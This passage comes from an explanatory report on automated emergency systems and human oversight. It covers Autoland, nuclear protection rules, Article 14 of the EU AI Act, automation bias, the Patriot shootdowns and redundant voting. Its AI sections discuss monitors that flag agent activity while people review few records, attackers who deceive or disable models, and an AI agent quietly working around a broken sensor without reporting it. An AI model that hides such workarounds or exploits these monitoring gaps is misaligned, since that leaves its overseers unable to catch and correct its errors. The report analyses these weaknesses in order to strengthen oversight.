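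After a loss of pressure, the equipment first takes the aircraft down to 15,000 feet. If the pilots do not intervene, it then starts Autoland, as AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* explains. The equipment therefore acts when the pilots are silent, but it takes the mildest useful action first.

Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and broadcast its intentions by radio. The system is designed to lower the flaps and landing gear near the airport, brake to a stop on the runway and shut down the engines. The aircraft landed safely at 2:19 p.m., 36 minutes after take-off. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called it the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in a real emergency.

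Neither pilot was incapacitated, and they could have switched Autoland off. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots chose to leave it on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were flying in cloud over mountains, with ice forming, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of the emergency systems.

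Meanwhile, the automatic radio call announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. Another pilot in the area told AIN that they also heard someone, apparently through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressurisation. The tower controller thought the King Air had no working radio and cleared other traffic out of its way. News coverage, including Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, then repeated the mistaken report of incapacitation. The operator later said that such reports were wrong and came solely from the system's automatic messages.

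According to published descriptions, Autoland had evidence that cabin pressure was low and that the pilots had not intervened, but it broadcast that they were incapacitated. The error hardly mattered for the landing, since an automatic landing was a reasonable response whether the pilots were unconscious or content to let the system fly. It mattered more for controllers and ambulance crews. "No response from the pilots" would have been accurate and just as urgent. As pilots come to trust Autoland more, healthy ones will leave it engaged more often, and silence will become weaker evidence of incapacitation.

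The pilots' oversight was also limited because they could only accept the whole emergency procedure or take back full control of the aircraft. A control that let them correct the radio message while Autoland kept flying would have given them a better choice.

The explanation of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer. The US Federal Aviation Administration said it was investigating, and the National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether to do so. Neither appears to have published any findings since. According to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, and this was still its only recorded use in an emergency. It succeeded with two healthy pilots ready to step in. Outside tests, Autoland has not yet been used in the emergency most associated with it,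 in which nobody aboard can fly.

### Starting a safety system but not cancelling it

Anyone aboard can start Autoland with a button, and a pilot can switch it off. Nuclear operators in the UK have less freedom. ONR expects a plant's design to let them start a safety system but prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action.

The reason is the difference between the two possible mistakes. An operator who starts a shutdown unnecessarily costs the owner some production, while one who cancels a necessary shutdown may cause an accident. Suppose an operator wants to cancel. Cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance that the emergency is false exceeds

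*L* / (*C* + *L*).

If an unanswered emergency does 100 times as much harm as a false activation, the operator should be about 99% sure that an alarm is false before cancelling the automated response. Few people could be that sure in the first minutes of a confusing event, so the system is better designed without a cancel button. But if a false activation does ten times as much harm as an unanswered emergency, the operator needs to be only about 9% sure, and leaving out the button would be reckless.

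Under the rule, operators should still be free to try to restore a safety system that fails to start or do its job, or to make the plant safe in another way. To do this, they need to see directly whether plant conditions have called for a safety action, whether the equipment has responded properly, and whether conditions have exceeded what it can handle. An owner who also wants operators to act early for commercial reasons has to show that they can't undo the actions of a functioning safety system.

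ONR's guide treats a safety action as correct if the protection signal, the output of the instruments that trigger the safety system, requires it, whether or not the emergency is real. During the first 30 minutes, operators should not be able to disable or weaken a functioning system while the signal still requires it. If faulty instruments continue to signal a need for shutdown, operators should be unable to stop it even when they are right about the fault. The engineers exercised human judgement earlier, when they chose the instruments and the limits.

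This trade-off is reasonable for a reactor, where the signal is simple, engineers have studied it for years, and an unnecessary shutdown does limited harm. It does not transfer easily to a general AI model. If the model's own assessment served as the protection signal, there would be no independent check on whether its action was correct, and an attacker who deceived the model would also prevent staff from cancelling the action. Designers could copy the nuclear rule where a simple, independent instrument triggers the action, but people should keep the power to cancel actions based only on the model's interpretation.

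### Reviewing the action and the authority

Reviewing decisions afterwards allows the most time and evidence, but it can't prevent the first mistake. Reviewers need a record of what the system detected, what it did and who replied. They also have to search for damage, complaints and alarms from other equipment, because the system's log will include false activations but may have no entry for an emergency it missed.

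A mandate also needs to specify whether the system reverses its action if nobody responds. The example mandate restores remote access after 60 minutes even if nobody has looked at the network. This is sensible if the block disrupts work and the attack has probably ended. If staff can work well without remote access, keeping the block until someone lifts it would be safer, because an intruder may just wait for the hour to pass.

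The last decision is whether the system should keep its authority. A false activation doesn't always justify withdrawing it, because a system sensitive enough to catch real emergencies will sometimes activate without one. Reviewers should compare the error rate and the harm with the estimates that justified the mandate, and change the trigger or the permitted actions if they don't match. Autoland shows that a system can be given authority in more aircraft without a public review of this kind. King Air Magazine counted just over 1,700 equipped aircraft soon after the Colorado landing, and the number passed 2,500 within the year, although there was apparently still no official account of the event.

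### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI safety components in the running of electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

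- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 requires approval beforehand only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise read the Act as permitting fully automated operation, as long as people can oversee it.

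The stop button is harder to apply to emergency systems than to most others, because halting software while it is defending a network may be unsafe in a way that halting a sorting machine is not. A provider would have to define a safe state for the software, perhaps one that keeps existing blocks in place while staff take over. The nuclear practice of preventing cancellation is also hard to reconcile with a right to override. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may permit that practice, although no official technical standard yet settles whether they do.

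As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for critical infrastructure on 2 August 2026, but an amending law dated 8 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It will now apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI built into products covered by EU safety law follows on 2 August 2028. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

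The amending law also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software sold only to improve efficiency or convenience does not qualify. Aircraft and machinery are treated differently because the same law changed the separate regulations that govern them, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes. Aviation law would therefore mainly govern an AI version of Autoland.

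Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act fits AI agents poorly. It assumes that a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk when it goes into use, while agents adapt and choose their own steps. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class. The first objection is weaker when an agent has a narrow mandate. If an agent can only block remote access, its overseers know what they may have to reverse, however it reached the decision.

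A company could also satisfy the procedure without providing effective oversight. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, so a person's mere presence is not enough. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can see whether the company assigned and trained someone, but can't easily see whether that person could overturn a bad decision. For emergency systems, the company could get some evidence of this by running unannounced drills with false activations and measuring how often the supervisor stops them before the veto window closes.

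## How well people supervise automatic systems

A supervisor makes an automatic system safer only by sometimes overruling it, and by usually being right to do so. If the system acts unless a person vetoes it, the average loss that the supervisor prevents per alarm is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* − *pwL*.

Here *w* is the chance that the supervisor blocks a real response or delays it too long, and the other letters mean the same as in the earlier rule for veto windows. The table uses invented figures for three supervisors of the same system, with *p* at 20%, *C* at 10 and *L* at 100.

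| Supervisor | False alarms stopped | Real responses blocked or too late | Loss prevented per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and practised | 50% | 5% | 3 |
| Trusts the system too much | 10% | 5% | −0.2 |
| Trusts the system too little | 90% | 50% | −2.8 |

The last two kinds of supervisor do more harm than good, though all three would look the same on an organisation chart. Research on supervision is mostly about the first kind turning into the second.

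### Why good automation makes supervision harder

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator will be to take over. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The machine does all the routine work, so the operator gets little practice. When the operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong, and the job demands more skill than normal.

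Practised operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. After years of only watching a machine, a practised operator can start to overshoot like a beginner. This also makes the instruments harder to interpret, because an odd reading could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction. Operators also gradually forget how the plant behaves. Bainbridge noted that the supervisors of the time had often run their plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

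Even a skilled person needs time to understand what is happening. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over because of an alarm has missed that preparation, and must either act on very little information or take time to find out more. ONR's 30-minute rule protects nuclear operators from having to make that choice.

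People also can't watch closely enough to stay ready. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive. This doesn't work well, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

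Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer uses fixed protective logic, an engineer can at least check later whether it followed its rules, but a general AI model may have no such rules to check.

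The paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. It applies most strongly to supervisors who have to take control of a process and keep it stable. A BART supervisor deciding whether a slowed train should stop needs much less manual skill and has more time to decide.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it make mistakes. It is one of the best-known demonstrations of automation bias, the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about.

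Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. Once the conference room door was closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

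All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. That group is small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. The experiment therefore shows that most people would follow a robot they had seen fail, but not that nearly everyone would.

The team also ran small exploratory studies with other kinds of failure. R&D World reports that across the whole project, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 11 of 16 who followed it. In some cases an experimenter had told participants the robot was broken. In others the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, but most people didn't leave the way they had come.

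The familiar route was full of smoke, so following the robot to another exit made some sense, although this can't explain the dark room. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers, mostly students, may have guessed they were in no danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. But in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The smoke and the alarm may have made the volunteers more trusting, in which case a calm classroom exercise would overestimate how critical supervisors will be in a crisis.

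People defer to other people as well as to machines. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants in a simulated emergency could follow a robot or a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. In a similar conflict in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. That is useful when the robot is right. But explanations only help people catch mistakes if they make bad directions less convincing, and a fluent AI model may be able to explain a wrong answer just as well as a right one.

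### Supervising AI advice and AI agents

People also struggle to correct software outside emergencies. Walter (2023), a policy brief on human oversight, cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Other studies cited in the brief found that people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and at deciding when to correct it.

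People supervising AI agents can fail because there is too much work to check, even before bias affects their judgment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that AI companies have published about agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records per thousand, people read about one in a million of all records, or fewer.

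Reading only 50 flagged records can be reasonable, because other AI systems filter the flagged records and are meant to pass on the worst. But those 50 can't show reviewers how much the monitors missed. To find that out, they would also need to read a random sample of unflagged records. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume puts reviewers under pressure either to approve work they haven't properly examined or to hand the reviewing to more AI.

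People can also supervise a system less carefully because it works well. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in fields including AI security and intelligence work. It found that as agents prove useful, operators read their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give up decisions they never meant to delegate. This finding rests on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument. It also means that an agent's real authority can grow while its written mandate stays the same.

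### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

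Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and a missed warhead would be catastrophic. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies. The Army originally advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but its guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles that were too fast for people to handle.

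The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As the aircraft began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an American report, puts it at under ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but neither leaves enough time for someone to work out from scratch what is in the airspace.

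The British inquiry found eight contributing factors. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because its programmers had based it on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could not try a second type of identification signal because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

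The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered general threats but did not focus on spotting false alarms. The crew followed the rules for self-defence, but the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to add a human check. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then caused a false ballistic missile track to appear on the screens. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. An interceptor launched, searched for the target with its own seeker and locked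 onto a US Navy F/A-18.

In this case, the safeguard contributed to the error. The same command meant "get ready" in one mode and "fire" in the other, and the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But the Board found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, and that conditions in Iraq were different. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties there, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. That is a very low error rate, but the two shootdowns were among only 11 American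 Patriot engagements.

Teaching crews to trust the system as a whole also ignored the differences between its kinds of alarm. Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. A crew could have had good reason to trust a ballistic-missile alarm and almost none to trust an anti-radiation-missile alarm.

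The Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came after that order, but according to Hawley it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because such missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

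An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. The crews had done what the Army taught them to do, and Hawley doubted they knew they had fired at an aircraft.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation, although the operator had little control over what the technology did. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. The better-known worry about a responsibility gap is the opposite, that nobody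 can fairly be blamed.

An operator may still deserve some of the blame. The tactical director gave the order and could have aborted the missile. Elish's point concerns how much control a person really had, which an investigator can check by asking what the person could see, how long they had, and whether their training covered the situation. If the inquiry ends with blaming the operator, the next operator will face the same ambiguous command.

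*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. The policies can also give officials a false sense of security, so that governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. They also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

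A supervisor who prevents some errors can still leave an organisation worse off, if the organisation adopts a system because it expects the supervisor to prevent more. Suppose a power company would accept at most one false isolation of its network a year. The software on offer would cause ten, but the company expects its supervisor to stop nine, so it buys the software without testing that expectation. The supervisor stops only three, which leaves seven false isolations a year. Without a supervisor to rely on, the company would have turned the software down.

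Green writes about government decisions, which usually allow more time than emergencies do. The argument that people can't supervise automated systems well is therefore stronger for emergencies, at least where the supervisor has to understand the situation from scratch. It is weaker where the supervisor only has to check one simple thing, like the crane driver in ONR's example. People can also reject a convincing false alarm under pressure, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 with a warning of nuclear attack.

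### Training and practice

One obvious remedy is to train supervisors better. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general ways of diagnosing a problem. Operators of the best automated systems may need the most training, because they learn the least from daily work.

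After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added similar scenarios to its Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. It also tested a new command post designed to show more of the airspace to the people who decide whether to fire. Yet Hawley's 2007 report found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common during that test. In 2013 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

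This discouraging record is not a fair test of good training. The crews in the first test had completed their courses without reaching the required standard, which also made it hard to judge the new command post. The Army had mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. These modest changes were not enough, and it is still unknown whether longer training built around difficult cases would work for Patriot.

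### Drills with injected faults

An organisation can also insert false alarms into normal work to keep supervisors alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study Bainbridge cites, people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

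If software produces one real false activation a year and the company adds one simulated false activation a month as a drill, 12 of the 13 that the supervisor sees each year will be drills. This gives the supervisor far more practice, but they may start to treat every strange event as a drill. Telling supervisors afterwards which events were drills would stop them from counting these as failures of the software. The drills should also include realistic emergencies in which the right choice is to let the system act, because otherwise a supervisor who vetoes everything would get a perfect score.

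In the robot study's main experiment, everyone who saw the robot get lost on the way to the conference room still followed it in the emergency. Robinette and colleagues found that only errors during the emergency itself deterred people, and some followed the robot even then. Showing a supervisor that the software sometimes misfiles a report may therefore do little to prepare them for a mistaken shutdown. This suggests that the drill should imitate the mistaken shutdown, at realistic speed and with the usual distractions.

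### Fewer and clearer decisions

Bainbridge recommended automating shutdown, rather than training operators to do it, wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. A process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge advised against building the process at all if nobody can build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

To make the decisions left to them, operators need to know what each control will do. Hawley mainly criticized Patriot's automatic mode for offering few points at which a person could influence an engagement without taking over entirely. Putting the launchers on standby added such a point, but it was poorly marked. A separate "fire" command that worked the same way in every mode would have let the tactical director prepare without firing.

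Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can keep the readings normal until the fault is beyond control, when the operator has to take over. An AI agent can cause the same kind of problem by working around a broken sensor without telling anyone. Requiring it to report each workaround would help only if there were few enough reports for someone to read.

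### A duty to show that supervisors catch errors

Walter would use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case. Green proposes a two-stage version for governments. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically before the agency could use the algorithm.

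For an emergency system, the evidence would have to cover both mistakes a supervisor can make. The organisation could run the same mixture of real and false alarms with and without the supervisor and compare the total harm, using the formula at the start of this section. It should test the people who will be on duty, at the hours they will work, and repeat the test as they get used to the system. Realism matters a great deal, because people treated an unreliable robot very differently once there was smoke in the hallway.

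If supervisors catch few errors, the organisation can still keep them, since they may be useful for repairs and recovery. But it should decide what the system may do as if nobody were watching. The power company's software, for example, might be allowed only to block remote access.

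## Voting among redundant systems, and what happens when some fail

When nobody has time to check a machine's decision, other machines can check it. Designers give the same decision to several redundant systems, called channels, and combine their outputs with a voting rule. Under a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, the overall system acts if at least *k* of its *n* channels call for action.

Two channels that err independently might each miss 1% of real emergencies and each call for action in 1% of the cases where there is no emergency. If either channel can trigger the action, a 1-out-of-2 rule, the pair misses an emergency only when both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The pair activates falsely when either channel does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. If both channels must call for action, the probability of a miss is 0.0199 and the probability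 of a false activation is 0.0001.

For any number of channels, let *m* be the chance that one channel misses a real emergency and *a* the chance that it activates falsely. The system misses an emergency when fewer than *k* channels detect it, so the binomial formula gives

P(missed emergency) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ (*n* choose *i*)(1 − *m*)ⁱ*m*ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where "*n* choose *i*" is the number of ways to pick *i* channels out of *n*. It activates falsely when at least *k* channels are wrong at once:

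P(false activation) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ (*n* choose *i*)*a*ⁱ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

With both error rates at 1%, the results are:

| Rule | Missed emergencies | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| 2-out-of-2 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |

Adding a second channel reduces either missed emergencies or false activations, but roughly doubles the other. Reducing both takes at least three channels. Adding a fourth while still requiring two votes to activate makes missed emergencies 75 times rarer and doubles false activations. These figures depend on the channels making errors independently, and real channels are rarely fully independent.

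### Choosing how many votes to require

The best *k* depends on the losses from a false activation and an unanswered emergency. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being real before four channels, each with a 1% error rate, assess it, and an unanswered emergency causes a loss of 100. The table shows the expected loss per 1,000 alarms for three values of the loss from a false activation.

| Votes required | False activation costs 1 | False activation costs 30 | False activation costs 1,000 |
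|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 31.5 | 946 | 31,523 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.55 | 14.3 | 474 |
| 3 of 4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 15 |
| 4 of 4 | 788 | 788 | 788 |

In the earlier power company example, blocking remote access by mistake did 1 unit of harm, and isolating the whole network with little preparation did 30. The same four channels could control both actions, with two votes needed for the block and three for the isolation. A mandate should therefore set the number of votes for each action separately.

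The rule behind the table is Horvitz's threshold, applied after counting the votes. If exactly *i* channels call for action, the system should act when

*p*(1 − *m*)ⁱ*m*ⁿ⁻ⁱ*L* > (1 − *p*)*a*ⁱ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ*C*,

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real before anyone counts the votes, and *L* and *C* mean the same as before. When the two error rates are equal, a two-two split leaves the odds where they started, so the system should act on two votes only if it would have acted on the alarm alone. With 1% error rates, each channel that switches sides changes the odds by a factor of 9,801. Acting on one vote out of four is then right only if *pL* is more than 9,801 times (1 − *p*)*C*.

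Requiring more votes slows the decision. If four AI models need 2, 3, 5 and 30 seconds to assess an alarm, a system that needs two votes can act after 3 seconds, but one that needs all four has to wait 30. The designers also have to decide how to count a model that never answers. Counting silence as a vote against action makes missed emergencies more likely, and counting it as a vote for action lets an attacker trigger the system by disabling models.

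### When one reactor channel fails

The NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, part of its 2001 standard specifications for plants designed by Combustion Engineering, describes a 2-out-of-4 system. Four separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure each important quantity, such as pressure, and compare it with a limit. The reactor shuts down when two channels measure the same quantity beyond its limit. A high pressure reading in one channel and a low coolant flow reading in another would not trigger a shutdown.

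Three channels would satisfy the regulations. The fourth lets staff take one out of service for repair or testing while the reactor runs. When a channel fails, staff have an hour to either trip or bypass it. A tripped channel counts as a permanent vote for shutdown, so one more vote from the other three is enough. If they bypass the channel, the system ignores it, and two of the other three must vote for shutdown.

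| State of the four channels | Rule in effect | Missed emergencies | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 2-out-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |
| One failed and tripped | 1-out-of-3 | 0.000001 | 0.0297 |
| One failed and bypassed | 2-out-of-3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Two failed, one tripped and one bypassed | 1-out-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| One bypassed, another dead without anyone knowing | 2-out-of-2 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |

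The error rates are again an illustrative 1%, not reactor measurements. Tripping the failed channel makes missed emergencies a quarter as common but false shutdowns 50 times as common. Bypassing it makes missed emergencies 75 times as common and halves false shutdowns. At these rates, tripping is better only if *pL* is more than 99 times (1 − *p*)*C*.

The NRC prefers bypassing a failed channel, because one more failure then can't cause a false shutdown or prevent a necessary one. It allows the bypass only for a limited time, 48 hours in the standard text. If staff have not repaired the channel by then, they must trip it. A slow repair therefore increases the owner's risk of unnecessary shutdowns rather than the public's risk of a missed emergency.

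If two channels fail, staff must bypass one and trip the other within an hour. If they bypassed both, a shutdown would require both remaining channels to agree, so a failure in either could prevent it. An interlock stops staff from bypassing the same measurement in two channels at once.

### Failures nobody has noticed

A channel that sends a false shutdown signal sets off an indicator, but a dead channel can look the same as a working one when there is no emergency. By itself, a dead channel in a 2-out-of-4 system does no more harm than a bypassed one. But if staff believe all four channels work and bypass another for maintenance, both remaining channels must respond to trigger a shutdown. A missed emergency then becomes about 5,000 times more likely than with four working channels.

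To find dead channels, staff compare the channels' readings about every 12 hours, since instruments measuring the same pressure should show about the same number. About every 92 days, they also feed a test signal into each channel to check that it trips at the right point.

More frequent checks greatly reduce the time a failed channel goes unnoticed. Suppose a channel fails once in ten years. If only the 92-day test can reveal the failure, it goes unnoticed for 46 days on average, and the channel is out of action about 1.3% of the time. If the 12-hour comparison reveals it, those figures fall to six hours and 0.007%.

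The NRC's *Issue 120* evaluated whether older plants should test more often, using figures for relays at one plant. A relay was unavailable 0.072% of the time when tested every 6 months and 0.22% when tested every 18 months. Both figures are consistent with a relay that fails about once in 350 years and stays broken, on average, for half the interval between tests. The NRC closed the issue in 1993 without new requirements. Its analysis had noted that more testing also increases human error and reduces redundancy, since a 2-out-of-4 system runs as 2-out-of-3 during a test.

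Equipment for bypassing channels can itself fail without being noticed. *Bypass Test Instrumentation for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2* (Miller, 1996), a Westinghouse report, identifies the worst such failure as a channel that stays bypassed after its panel shows that it is back to normal. A technician might then bypass a second channel, which in a 2-out-of-3 system would leave only one vote, and the reactor could not shut down automatically however bad conditions became. The design therefore uses key switches, status lights and a control room warning, and a bypass ends if its equipment loses power.

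Comparing channels works well for pressure gauges because they give a meaningful reading all the time. An AI model that outputs only "attack" or "no attack" will output "no attack" almost every day, whether or not it could detect an attack. Matching outputs from four models on a quiet day are therefore very little evidence that all four are working. Staff would have to test each model regularly with simulated attacks, and the bypass rules would have to cover the model under test.

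### Middle values and the voter

For continuous readings, engineers often take the median, a method called middle-value selection. If three thermometers read 300, 302 and 900 degrees, the median is 302, while the average is about 501, far from all three readings. If one of three instruments is faulty, the median stays within the range of the two good readings, however wrong the faulty one is.

Acting when the median of three readings passes a limit is the same as 2-out-of-3 voting, because the median is above the limit exactly when at least two readings are. The median also gives the system a number, which is useful when it has to decide how strongly to act as well as whether to act.

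The voter, the part that combines the channels' answers, can fail too. Suppose the channels in a 2-out-of-3 system together miss 3 in 10,000 emergencies, and the voter fails to pass on 10 in 10,000 of those they detect. The whole system then misses about 13 in 10,000, and even perfect channels would only reduce that to 10.

The Combustion Engineering design avoids this by using six small voting circuits, one for each possible pair of its four channels. Any one of these circuits can open all the circuit breakers that supply power to the control rod drives. Without power, the rods fall into the reactor and stop the reaction.

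The breakers act as a final vote. Electricity reaches each half of the rods by two parallel routes, and each route has two breakers in a row. Separate circuits open the two breakers, so if one sticks closed, the other still cuts the power on that route and the rods can drop. The second route keeps the rods up if a breaker opens by mistake. Operators can also open the breakers with push buttons.

The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report* describes a later design with four separate divisions of voting logic. Each division receives the results from all four sets of sensors and applies the 2-out-of-4 rule. The system then takes a second vote among the divisions. Staff can bypass one division, leaving a 2-out-of-3 vote among the others, but interlocks prevent them from bypassing a second.

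These voters are much simpler than the instruments they compare, so engineers can test them thoroughly. That advantage disappears if the channels are AI models that answer in prose and another AI model has to judge whether the answers agree. A designer can keep the voter simple by making each model choose from a short list of actions.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

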